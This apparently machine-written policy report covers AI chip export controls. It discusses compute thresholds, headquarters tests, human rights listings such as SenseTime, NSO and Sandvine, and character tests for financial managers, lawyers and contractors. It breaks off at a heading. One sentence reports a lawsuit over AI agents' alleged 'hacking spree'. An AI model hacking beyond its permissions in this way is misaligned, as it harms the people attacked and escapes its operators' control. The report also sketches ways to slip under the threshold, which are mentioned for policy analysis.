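Computing power counts as "significant" above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. To find a chip's TPP, an engineer multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the sum is:

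1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H200 has the same computing power, so the same number of H200s would reach the threshold. The tariff allows a rough check. The H200 falls in the lower of the tariff's two bands, which runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP, and it would take between 686 and 857 chips in that band to reach the threshold.

Developers usually install these chips in servers of eight, so 758 chips would fill about 95 servers. The Asterisk essay gave prices of $10,000 to $40,000 per chip in 2023, which would put the total at roughly $8 million to $30 million. That is a large purchase for a university but a small one for a leading AI company. Newer chips are faster, so a data centre needs fewer of them to reach the threshold.

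An operator cannot escape the limit by dividing its chips among "linked" data centres, because the rule counts them together. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres run by separate operators, for 2,100 chips in all. If none of the data centres had other such customers, each would stay below the threshold at about 11.1 million TPP. The company could easily run three smaller projects this way. It would find it hard to train a single large model across the three sites without connecting them, and connecting them might make them "linked".

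The threshold does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. BIS exempted them because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, which is harder to check than where a company has its head office. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and use some of them at night to train a language model. The data centre's owner might not notice, because owners often cannot see what customers are running. The exemption also applies regardless of any harm that recommender systems themselves might do, for instance by promoting posts that incite violence.

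### Five countries and an American exception

The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Johnson reports that the Commerce Secretary chose these countries because of a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

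Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that someone reports the shipments (every month, according to Stan). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one to use the same chips there.

Singapore's government objected to the suspicion, calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and denying that it condones companies that use their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Teo was in effect asking the United States to distinguish among companies in Singapore, which the rule does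 in advance only for American ones.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, also distinguished between companies by nationality in his response. He said in December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies making chips there export them only to the United States. But it would not agree to anything that prevented companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The United States can set conditions for its own companies and technology, but it needs the host government's help to find out what everyone else in the country is doing.

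### Nationality as a substitute for trust

Tests of this kind are quick to apply. The two officials who disagreed about the telephone company's human rights plan could agree on where its head office is in minutes. A seller can usually work out whether it needs a licence before signing a contract, and a buyer refused because its parent company is in Shanghai would find it hard to dispute the location. Officials also have less room to favour a friend, at least in deciding who needs a licence, because the location of a head office is public record.

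Location also matters for diversion, which the November rule is meant to stop. *No Red Flags*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Some of that gap is innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made, Taiwan counts them by their next stop, and the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. But shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Customs figures cannot identify the buyers, but they support closer checks on those routes.

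The same report gives a reason to doubt the American exception. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips, and add that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Because those chips never leave the country, the export rules do not stop a Chinese developer from using more than 758 H100s in Texas, although they restrict the same service from Thailand.

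A company's headquarters can also be hard to determine. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. Stan calls it a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. Both reporters were covering the same rule on the same day, so a data centre owner in Indonesia may also struggle to tell. A company can also move its head office while keeping the same managers, staff and customers. The duty to investigate owners helps with this, but it requires the kind of judgement about control and influence that the headquarters test was supposed to avoid.

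The exception also doesn't exclude careless American companies. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what a headline on one of Johnson's articles called its AI agents' "summer hacking spree". The court has not yet ruled, but even if California wins, OpenAI will still be headquartered in the United States, so a seller could ship chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

Suppose a Singaporean company trains models to read medical scans. It tests each model for dangerous abilities, lets outside researchers inspect its work and has never had a Chinese owner or customer. None of this exempts it from needing a licence, even for its first advanced chip. It can describe its precautions in its application, but an official must then decide whether to trust it. American companies avoid this judgement because they pass the headquarters test.

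## Human rights tests in export control

Under the chip rules of 2026, US officials mostly check where a buyer is based, but other parts of export law require officials to judge whether a sale will help someone abuse human rights. The European Union wrote such a test into its 2021 regulation on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The United States considers human rights when reviewing licence applications and deciding which companies to put on the Entity List. Both systems have dealt mainly with surveillance technology, but the Entity List also affects whether several Chinese AI companies can buy American chips.

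### What Article 5 requires

EU governments control most dual-use exports through a shared list, which has more than 1,800 items according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The list includes equipment for intercepting phone calls and systems for operating spyware. Because new products appear faster than governments can add them, Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation also covers surveillance products that are not on the list, which lawyers call a catch-all control.

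Under the article, an exporter needs a licence if a national licensing authority tells it that a product is, or may be, intended at least partly for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or of the laws of war. If the exporter learns of such an intention through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

The authority can demand a licence when a product "may be" intended for abuse, but the exporter has to report a sale only if it is "aware" of the intention. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), awareness means positive knowledge, and a theoretical risk is not enough. But an exporter can't escape the duty to report by choosing not to find out. Germany's export authority warns companies that "passivity does not protect", as Human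 Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports.

Suppose a Danish company wants to sell an unlisted phone-tracking tool to a foreign interior ministry. The ministry signs a statement that it will track only terrorists. Two years earlier, UN investigators reported that the ministry had used a similar tool to find and jail protesters. The company's managers suspect this will happen again, but they can argue that they do not know it. If they stay silent, the authority can still demand a licence, but only if it learns of the sale another way. Human Rights Watch points out that reporting the risk is against the exporter's interest.

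### How the guidelines define serious abuse

*Cybersurveillance and human rights-based catch-all controls* (2022), a note from the Belgian research group GRIP, warned that the regulation's poorly defined human rights terms could leave exporters unsure of the law. The Commission published the guidelines in October 2024, three years after the regulation took effect, partly to reduce this uncertainty.

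Under the guidelines, whether a violation is "serious" depends on its nature and consequences. Systematic or widespread violations usually qualify, and a single violation can qualify if its effects on people are severe enough. Exporters can look for findings by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe. Such findings are significant but not required. They make the test easier to apply, because an export manager can look up a UN report without settling a moral question.

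The guidelines also list warning signs, including advertising a product for covert surveillance, reports that someone has misused a similar product, and a buyer's obvious ties to a government with a record of repression. A compliance officer could check most of these in an afternoon, but could not determine from any of them whether a particular buyer intends abuse, which is what Article 5 is about.

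The definition of the product causes more trouble. Article 5 covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people, meaning that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design. It is unclear whether this includes face recognition. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, doubts that software counts as covert if it works on footage from cameras that everyone can see. But under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone diverts the footage to a purpose unknown to the people filmed. A company that sells police software for following a religious minority through the streets could therefore find support for either answer. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but SIPRI notes that the published guidelines contain none.

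Sweden's export authority gave Human Rights Watch a similar reason why controls may not cover devices that extract data from locked phones. The Swedish company MSAB sells such devices worldwide, and trade data show exports to India every year from 2023. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone in India had misused them, but Indian authorities have been accused of using other tools to hack the phones of activists and journalists.

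AI chips almost certainly fall outside Article 5, because chipmakers design them for general-purpose computing. A European supplier could know exactly how a repressive police force planned to use its chips and still have no duty under this article to report the sale.

### Licences and refusals

In 2024, EU governments received 320 applications to export surveillance items to 71 destinations. Of these applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems. The governments approved 293 applications and refused 13, or about 4% of the decisions. In 2023 they issued 330 licences and refused 20, or nearly 6%, according to the European Commission.

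Companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to block, so a low refusal rate does not prove that governments are lax. The figures are also of little use for assessing Article 5, because they combine listed and unlisted products and the Commission publishes refusals only as an EU-wide total. SIPRI judged in October 2024 that governments and exporters had made limited use of the catch-all control.

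Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states, and seven supplied their data. The replies showed that Bulgaria had licensed exports of spyware, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and that Poland had licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have well-documented records of spying on journalists and critics. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and found none.

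These products belonged to categories already on the control list, so the outcome did not depend on an exporter's honesty. Officials saw the applications and approved the sales. EU rules on arms exports require governments to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the goods for repression, while the dual-use regulation only requires governments to take such considerations into account.

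The Commission told Human Rights Watch that it might begin evaluating the regulation as early as May 2026. Human Rights Watch wants governments to publish the exporter, end user, destination and outcome of each application, with reasons. Outsiders could then check whether a government treats similar buyers alike. The Commission has resisted even linking products to destinations, because so few companies sell these products that the figures might identify them.

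### Human rights in American licensing

American officials have long considered human rights when licensing police equipment, such as restraints. Since October 2020 they have also considered them for nearly all other controlled goods. The standard is broad, and because licence files are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often it changes a decision.

The Entity List is more visible because BIS publishes the names. American suppliers need a licence to send listed companies goods that would otherwise need none, and officials often start from a presumption of denial. According to BIS's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the End-User Review Committee can list a company only if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy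 interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard requires some evidence, but much less than a criminal conviction does.

The general test does not mention human rights. BIS treats them as a foreign policy interest, and in March 2023 it amended its rules to confirm that protecting human rights worldwide can justify a listing. A company that helps a government persecute people can therefore be listed even if it has broken no American law.

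### SenseTime, Megvii and Xinjiang

In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, citing repression, mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang (Hughes Hubbard, *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List*, 2019). Twenty were government bodies, mostly police bureaus. The other eight were companies, including the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

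The finding against the companies was vaguer than the one against the police. BIS accused the companies of "enabling activities contrary to the foreign policy interests of the United States", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019). BIS did not publish a separate account of what SenseTime or Megvii had sold, to which police bureau or when. "Enabling" could cover both a company that built software to pick out Uyghur faces and one whose ordinary cameras the police bought through a dealer, though most people would judge the two very differently.

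The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time BIS had listed companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods covered by American export rules. BIS cut off the companies' supplies because of their own conduct at home, which is close to what supporters of an ethical test for chip buyers want.

The listing had effects beyond trade. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to WorldECR (2019), a trade journal. But a listing restricts only what a company can receive. SenseTime kept its Chinese customers, and in December 2021 it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong.

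### NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can secretly take over a phone. In July 2021 journalists revealed that governments had used Pegasus against dozens of reporters, activists and others. BIS listed NSO that November, along with Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, and one company each from Russia and Singapore.

BIS said it had evidence that the Israeli companies had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists and others (Bing, 2021, *U.S. blacklists Israeli hacking tool vendor NSO Group*, Reuters). This was more specific than the accusation against the Chinese companies, because BIS identified a product and the kinds of people targeted, though it did not name the customers or victims. Outside researchers supplied some of those details by examining infected phones. One group found Pegasus on the phones of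 journalists, activists and a UN worker in Armenia, along with substantial evidence that Azerbaijan was a customer.

NSO said it was "dismayed" and argued that its products supported American security by preventing terrorism and crime, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer*. It asked the government to reverse the decision. Its defence relied partly on loyalty to American aims. Even if true, it did not answer the complaint about journalists, since a government can use the same spyware against both terrorists and reporters.

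The listing made it harder for NSO to buy American technology, but it did not stop NSO from selling spyware, and it did not bind other governments. Human Rights Watch reports that Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO, appears to hold Bulgarian export licences that run until 2028.

### How Sandvine got off the list

Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it passes through a network. Internet providers use it to manage congestion and detect attacks, and governments can use it to block websites. BIS listed the company in February 2024 for supplying the technology to Egypt, whose government had used it to block news and target political figures and activists, according to Export Compliance Daily.

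BIS announced Sandvine's removal on 21 October 2024, and it took effect two days later. By then Sandvine had new owners and a new board, and its chief executive had agreed to leave. The company had admitted past misuse of its products and called its earlier response insufficient. It had also promised to set up an ethics committee, hire a human rights adviser and give 1% of its profits to groups that protect digital rights.

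Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, made its most important promise in a statement on its website. It would leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as non-democratic. It had already left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, with deadlines of 31 March 2025 for Egyptian government customers and 31 December 2025 for the rest. Using a published index turned the vague aim of no longer helping repressive governments into a list of countries that anyone could check.

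An index measures countries, though, and elected governments can also spy on journalists. The digital rights group Access Now raised this objection in *Proceed with caution* (2024) and asked how Sandvine would prevent abuse by its remaining customers. The group welcomed the reforms but thought the company's removal from the list was premature. The removal came eight months after the listing and about a month after Sandvine announced its plans, so officials were relying partly on promises. Access Now wanted the government to publish its criteria for removal and put companies on probation afterwards.

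Sandvine had help meeting criteria that outsiders could not see. It consulted the Commerce and State Departments as it developed its reforms. Its law firm helped identify the changes and argued its case to officials, according to Paul, Weiss' *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*. These consultations gave officials a chance to demand real changes, and removal from the Entity List still needed a unanimous vote. But a smaller company without expensive lawyers might never learn what it had to do.

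The removal ended all the Entity List restrictions. The two departments promised to monitor the company closely, and the committee could list it again. The business became AppLogic Networks on 3 March 2025. In January 2026 it announced that Sandvine had completed its exit from "over 20" non-democracies on 31 December, which may not mean all 24.

In February 2026, eleven human rights and media organisations asked for proof. Their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), reported that Egypt was blocking at least 630 websites and asked whether the company's equipment was still involved. In a letter to Access Now, AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine did business or owned any hardware in Egypt, and mentioned periodic reports to the US government on Sandvine's compliance. But a customer normally owns the equipment it has bought,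 so Sandvine could have left Egypt completely while its old machines went on blocking news sites.

The company's standing has continued to improve. On 16 November 2026, after a year as an observer, it became a full member of the Global Network Initiative, a forum of companies, investors, academics and campaigners (Legorreta, 2026, *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*). Membership shows that the company is willing to discuss its conduct with critics, but it does not resolve the question about the machines in Egypt.

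### Conduct or foreign policy?

One objection to these listings is that governments use human rights to justify decisions made for other reasons. The legal test supports this objection because it refers to American interests and not to victims. So does the timing of the 2019 listings, which Baker McKenzie saw as part of a growing use of the Entity List against Chinese companies that year, including Huawei and developers of supercomputers.

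The NSO and Sandvine cases are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Israel and Canada are close partners of the United States, which gained no obvious advantage over a rival by listing their companies. Foreign policy may have mattered more in deciding who could get off the list. Sandvine could leave Egypt and keep its customers in democracies, but SenseTime could hardly promise to leave China, and the Chinese government might punish it for refusing to work with the police.

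Defenders of the listings can also reply that claims of documented abuse can be checked. An engineer can test whether a network is blocking a news site and sometimes identify the equipment responsible. A researcher can find spyware on a journalist's phone. If BIS wrongly accused a company of selling to Egypt, the company could point to the factual mistake, whereas a company that BIS simply called "unethical" would have no claim that specific to disprove.

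This is a good reason to prefer "supplied equipment that a government used to block news sites" to "ethical" in a test for chip buyers. But it answers only part of the objection. Even when facts show that a company qualifies for a listing, officials still choose which qualifying companies to list. They must also decide how much responsibility a supplier bears for its customers, and the word "enabling" gives them little guidance. Publishing the evidence against each company would make selective treatment easier to spot. The government could also have someone outside its trade and security departments investigate, as in Norway, where an independent council recommends which companies the state fund should exclude.

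A test based on documented abuse is also much more useful when "ethical" means respecting human rights than when it means preventing a catastrophe. Researchers can often find victims of human rights abuses and trace the technology used against them, but regulators would want to act against a catastrophe before there was any abuse to document. A new AI company with no customers would have a clean record even if it was building its first model carelessly.

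## Character tests for financial firms, lawyers and government contractors

When BIS blacklists a company over human rights, it is responding to past harm. Regulators of finance and law have to judge people before letting them into the business, and legislators usually give them a standard about as broad as "ethical". British law requires senior managers of financial companies to be "fit and proper". American states require new lawyers to have "good moral character", and the US government buys only from companies it considers "responsible". Officials and judges have had decades to work out what evidence these standards require.

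### "Fit and proper" managers in British finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial companies in the United Kingdom. Before appointing someone to certain senior jobs, a company must be satisfied that the candidate is fit and proper and then apply to the FCA for approval. The FCA may approve the candidate only if it is also satisfied that they are fit and proper for that particular job. Companies apply the same test to a second group of staff, whom they certify themselves.

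Parliament did not define "fit and proper". Under the FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), the most important considerations are honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. For honesty, the FCA lists 13 matters to consider, including criminal convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, investigations by any regulator, dismissal from a position of trust, and a management role in a business that became insolvent. Most of these are events that somebody else has recorded, so an official can check them without assessing the candidate's personality. The last item is broader and covers whether the candidate has been truthful in all dealings with regulators and is willing to follow the rules.

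Evidence of competence includes training, experience and enough time to do the job. To judge financial soundness, the FCA looks at unpaid court debts and bankruptcies, but it does not count limited means against anyone.

None of these facts decides a case automatically. The FCA considers how serious, how old and how relevant to the job a conviction is, along with the candidate's explanation and any evidence of rehabilitation. The facts are easy to check, but the decision takes judgement, and the FCA says it is impossible to list every relevant matter.

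The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, which took effect in September 2026, explains when conduct in private life counts. Dishonesty always counts. Other private misconduct counts if it shows a material risk that the person will break financial rules, and a "remote or speculative" risk is not enough. Staff may lawfully post controversial opinions on social media without putting their fitness in doubt, even if colleagues are upset. Serious misconduct can also disqualify someone who is unlikely to repeat it at work, if employing them would undermine public confidence in the regulatory system, so this test has little to do with predicting behaviour. The FCA accepts that companies may reasonably leave this judgement to the regulator.

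A candidate can challenge a refusal. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA must first send a warning notice with its reasons and allow time for a reply. If it then refuses, the candidate or the company can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA. The tribunal can't normally approve the candidate itself, but it can send the case back and tell the FCA to reconsider in light of its findings. However, the FCA may discuss a candidate informally with the company, and some companies withdraw the application when they hear of its doubts, which leaves no decision to challenge.

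### Approving an AI company's managers

The FCA also sets conditions for companies, but it gives fit and proper approval to a named person for a specific job. This is partly because honesty is easier to assess in a person than in an organisation whose staff and owners change, and partly because good staff help the company obey the rules. According to *Fit and proper*, a guide by the law firm Farrer & Co, a company must consider at least once a year whether the FCA has grounds to withdraw a person's approval.

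A chip regulator that copied this approach would approve particular managers at each AI company, perhaps the chief executive, the head of security and whoever decides that a model is safe to release. If a head of testing hid a failed safety test and then left to start a new company, the regulator would find the misconduct by checking the manager's record, even though the new company has no history. The regulator could also remove one manager without cutting off the whole company's chips. Officials might be more willing to do this because it does less damage.

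Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows why such a test can be hard to apply. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed him as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and OpenAI later said that an outside law firm's review had found that his conduct did not require his removal. Under a test like the FCA's, Altman would have to disclose the dismissal. The list of 13 matters would ensure that the regulator considered it, but the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give to the board's accusation, his return and the review.

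Competence would be even harder to test at AI companies. The FCA can refer to established training requirements for many financial jobs, but researchers still disagree about how to develop the most powerful AI systems safely. Even a manager who is honest, experienced and solvent may openly pursue a plan that is too dangerous.

### Schware and the link to the job

American bar examiners use an even broader phrase, "good moral character". Two men they rejected, who had admitted or were suspected of links to the Communist Party, took their cases to the US Supreme Court.

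In December 1953, as he was finishing law school in New Mexico, Rudolph Schware applied to take the state's bar examination. The examiners refused. At a hearing he later requested, they told him their reasons were that he had used false names, police had arrested him several times, and he had belonged to "subversive organizations".

In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court went through these reasons one at a time. Schware had used an Italian name in the 1930s to get work from employers who discriminated against Jews, and to organise his fellow workers. Police had arrested him during a dock strike in 1934 and released him without charge. In 1940 prosecutors charged him with recruiting volunteers for the Spanish Civil War, but dropped the case before trial. He had left the Communist Party that year, and the party was lawful while he was a member. Since then he had served as a paratrooper, raised a family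 and run a business to pay for his studies. The examiners called no witnesses against him.

The Court ruled that New Mexico had violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. A state may require good moral character, but any requirement must have a "rational connection" with a person's fitness or ability to practise law. Even under a proper standard, officials need some evidence to find that an applicant fails it. The Court added that an arrest shows little more than that someone suspected the person of an offence.

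The same reasoning would help an AI company challenge a weak refusal. If a regulator turned the company down because police had once questioned its founder at a protest, the founder could reply that the questioning proved nothing and had nothing to do with handling chips safely. A finding that the founder had lied to inspectors about where the company kept its chips would be much harder to dismiss.

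### Konigsberg's two cases

The Court ruled for Raphael Konigsberg, a former social worker and army officer who had passed the California bar examination, on the same day it decided Schware's case. California's examiners had rejected him for failing to prove that he had good character and that he did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government. A former Communist had testified that Konigsberg attended party meetings in 1941, though she did not identify him convincingly. Konigsberg denied advocating violence but refused to answer questions about party membership because he believed the Constitution protected his political opinions.

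Forty-two people who knew him, including a rabbi, a Catholic priest and several lawyers, had vouched for his character. Almost all the examiners' questions were about his politics, and none asked directly about his honesty.

The U.S. Supreme Court called "good moral character" an "unusually ambiguous" term that people could define in almost unlimited ways, depending on their attitudes and prejudices. It warned that officials could easily use such a phrase to exclude people arbitrarily. It also noted that California's courts had in practice read the phrase more narrowly, finding bad character in applicants who had committed forgery, obtained money by deceit or lied in their applications. The Court found nothing of that kind in Konigsberg's record, so it overturned the refusal.

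The examiners then held new hearings. Konigsberg presented more evidence of his good character, which nobody rebutted, but still refused to discuss party membership. This time the examiners warned him that they could not certify him without an answer, and they rejected him for obstructing their investigation.

In *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's second refusal to admit Konigsberg to the bar. The majority reasoned that applicants had to prove their good character, and that refusing to answer relevant questions could prevent a state from testing their evidence. Examiners could therefore reject an applicant for not answering, provided that they had given a warning first and no legal privilege protected the answer. Communist Party membership alone would not have proved bad character, but a "yes" could have led to questions about what Konigsberg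 had done as a member. The majority added that he could remove the obstacle at any time by answering.

Justice Hugo Black, who had written the 1957 opinion, dissented. He argued that the examiners had produced no new evidence against Konigsberg and that no California statute or rule made silence a reason for exclusion.

Black's objection points to a real danger that officials who could not lawfully reject someone for political opinions might instead ask about those opinions and reject the person for refusing to answer. The majority found no sign that California's examiners had planned this, but a court would seldom find proof of such a plan.

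Even so, the 1961 decision is useful to a regulator judging AI companies, because the companies hold much of the evidence. Officials may be unable to prove that a developer is careless, but they can easily prove that it didn't provide the results of a particular safety test after they asked for them and warned it what would happen if it refused. The requests would have to be narrow enough for a cautious company to meet. A company might refuse to hand over a copy of its model's weights, for example, just to protect them from theft.

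### The constitutional objection to vague laws

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague, because it is unfair to expect people to obey a law when they can't tell what it requires. A vague law also lets officials decide cases according to their own preferences. Courts demand the most precision from criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. They usually accept looser wording in business regulation, where companies can hire lawyers and ask the regulator what it means.

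Both arguments apply to a law that lets only "ethical" companies buy chips. A developer could not tell from the word "ethical" whether to spend its money on testing for dangerous abilities, screening its customers or withdrawing from countries with repressive governments. An official could reject one company for publishing its models and its rival for keeping them secret.

But the bar cases suggest that a court would be reluctant to strike down the whole law. In 1957 the justices criticised the phrase "good moral character" but left it in place, overturning the two refusals of admission because the evidence did not support them. By 1961 all 50 states had a character requirement for lawyers, and the majority said nobody could reasonably question its validity. In 1971 the Court rejected a challenge to New York's version, partly because long use had given it a fairly settled meaning and the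 state's courts had read it narrowly. Congress has used equally broad wording elsewhere, such as the "public interest" test for companies that handle controlled drugs.

An American AI company would therefore probably do better to challenge a particular refusal than the word "ethical". If it did challenge the word, it would have one advantage over Konigsberg, because lawyers had argued about good moral character for generations, while no court has built up a body of decisions on what makes an AI company ethical. A judge would have less reason to assume that everyone knows what the word means. The regulator could reduce the risk of losing such a challenge by publishing detailed guidance, as the FCA does. Most foreign buyers could not use these constitutional arguments.

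### "Responsible" government contractors

The US government applies a character test to companies every time it awards a contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, a bidder must show that it has, among other things, enough money, the necessary skills and "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". If the official in charge finds no clear sign that a bidder is responsible, they must treat it as not responsible, and they must record their reasons if the bidder would otherwise have won the contract. If the bidder is a small business, the official must also refer the case to the Small Business Administration, a separate agency that can overrule the finding.

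The government can also debar a company, which excludes it from new contracts across the executive branch. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* lists the permitted causes. Some require a conviction or a civil judgment, for example for fraud, bribery, bid-rigging or falsifying records. For others, officials need only show that the misconduct more likely than not took place. These include seriously breaching a government contract, owing more than $10,000 in overdue federal taxes, and knowingly failing to report credible evidence of certain crimes connected with a contract. Even this detailed list ends with a broad standard, which covers any other cause serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility". Separate powers cover suppliers that the government considers a security risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

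The word "present" matters because the regulation allows debarment only to protect the government, not to punish, so an official has to judge whether the company is trustworthy now. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that debarment is optional even when a listed cause exists. Exclusions written into statutes, by contrast, are often mandatory and meant to punish.

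An official who proposes to debar a company must tell it the conduct and the listed cause behind the proposal. The company then has 30 days to reply. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and no court has convicted it or found it liable, it can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and confront the government's witnesses. A company that loses receives written reasons and can ask a federal court to review the decision. Buyers of restricted chips generally cannot seek court review.

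The weak point is that a company cannot win new contracts from the moment the official proposes debarment. The government can therefore exclude it "before ever asking the contractor to give its side of the story", as Law360's *How Gov't Use Of Suspension And Debarment Has Evolved* puts it. Officials can also suspend a company during an investigation if they have adequate evidence and need to act immediately. A suspension can last up to 18 months, or longer if legal proceedings have begun. Even a short interruption could hurt an AI developer while chips are scarce, because competitors would take the chips it had hoped to buy.

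Debarment should generally last no more than three years. Officials can extend it to protect the government, but not solely on the facts that justified the original debarment. They can also shorten it, for instance after a genuine change of owners or managers. A company cannot escape debarment simply by changing its name, because officials can apply it to a new business with similar owners, managers or main employees, after naming that business and giving it a chance to reply.

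### How much reform counts

Before debarring a company, the official should consider 17 factors, many of which concern how the company responded to the misconduct. They include whether it reported the misconduct itself, cooperated with investigators, paid what it owes, disciplined the people at fault and introduced better controls. The official also considers whether the company's managers accept that the misconduct was serious. Once a cause for debarment exists, the company has to convince the official that it is now responsible.

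Suppose thieves copy the weights of an AI company's most capable model. If any serious security failure meant permanently losing access to restricted chips, the company's managers would be tempted to hide the theft. They would have a reason to call the regulator that day if a prompt report and a repaired system counted strongly in the company's favour and concealment counted against it.

Giving credit for reform can also favour large companies, which can afford new ethics departments and lawyers to present them to officials. The government may find a large supplier hard to replace, and the head of an agency can keep doing business with an excluded company by stating compelling reasons in writing. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports 1,256 debarments and 415 suspensions in the 2020 financial year, but these totals do not show whether officials treat large and small companies alike. Official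 reports are also published late. When Jenner & Block prepared *Suspension and Debarment FY 2025 by the Numbers*, the newest one available covered the 2023 financial year. However, a public database lists each current exclusion with its cause and end date.

The European Union gives reformed companies a firmer right to compete for public contracts. Under its 2014 directive on public procurement, a company that has committed an offence or grave professional misconduct can still bid if it proves that it has corrected itself, which lawyers call self-cleaning. It must have paid, or promised to pay, compensation for any damage, explained the facts fully by cooperating with investigators, and made concrete changes to its technology, organisation or staff to prevent a repeat. If the evidence is sufficient, the public buyer must let the company compete. If the buyer rejects the evidence, it must give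 reasons. A company cannot use this route while a court's final judgment bars it from public contracts. Where no judgment has fixed the period, exclusion can last at most five years after a conviction for the most serious offences and three years after other misconduct.

An American official must consider a company's reforms but need not accept them, while a European buyer must accept them if they meet the test. The European rule protects companies better against a hostile official. But the official still has to decide whether the reforms are sufficient, and a company can write an impressive new policy much faster than it can change how its engineers work.

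### A character test for chip buyers

A workable character test for chip buyers would start from a list of misconduct rather than the word "ethical". The list might include lying to a regulator about a safety test, concealing the theft of a model and passing on chips without permission. An investigator can prove or disprove each of these. Officials would probably also want a catch-all, since nobody can predict every kind of misconduct in a new industry. A legislature could limit the catch-all by requiring officials to explain why the unlisted conduct is as serious as the acts on the list.

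Each item should also have a clear link to the handling of chips or powerful models. Copying the whole contractor list would not meet this requirement. A company that owes $10,000 in tax may be a poor choice for a government contract, but the debt is little evidence of whether it will keep a dangerous model secure.

Written reasons would let a refused company correct mistakes and show others what to avoid. Governments often object that reasons could expose secret intelligence. American contracting rules partly address this objection. A suspension notice must describe the alleged misconduct clearly enough for the company to respond, but it need not disclose the government's evidence. A chip regulator could likewise keep an informant's identity secret while telling a company that it is accused of sending 500 chips to an unauthorised buyer in March.

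An excluded company also needs a way to regain the right to buy chips. The rules should include a fixed period of exclusion and published conditions for ending it early, so that the company doesn't have to work out those conditions in private talks with officials, as Sandvine did. Publishing the conditions would also let outsiders check whether a company had met them before it could buy chips again.

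New companies are still hard to judge because they have no record. American contracting officials may not accept or reject a bidder solely because it lacks a relevant performance history, so they have to look at its staff, equipment and controls. A chip regulator would have to assess new AI companies the same way.

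## Registration to handle controlled drugs and dangerous pathogens

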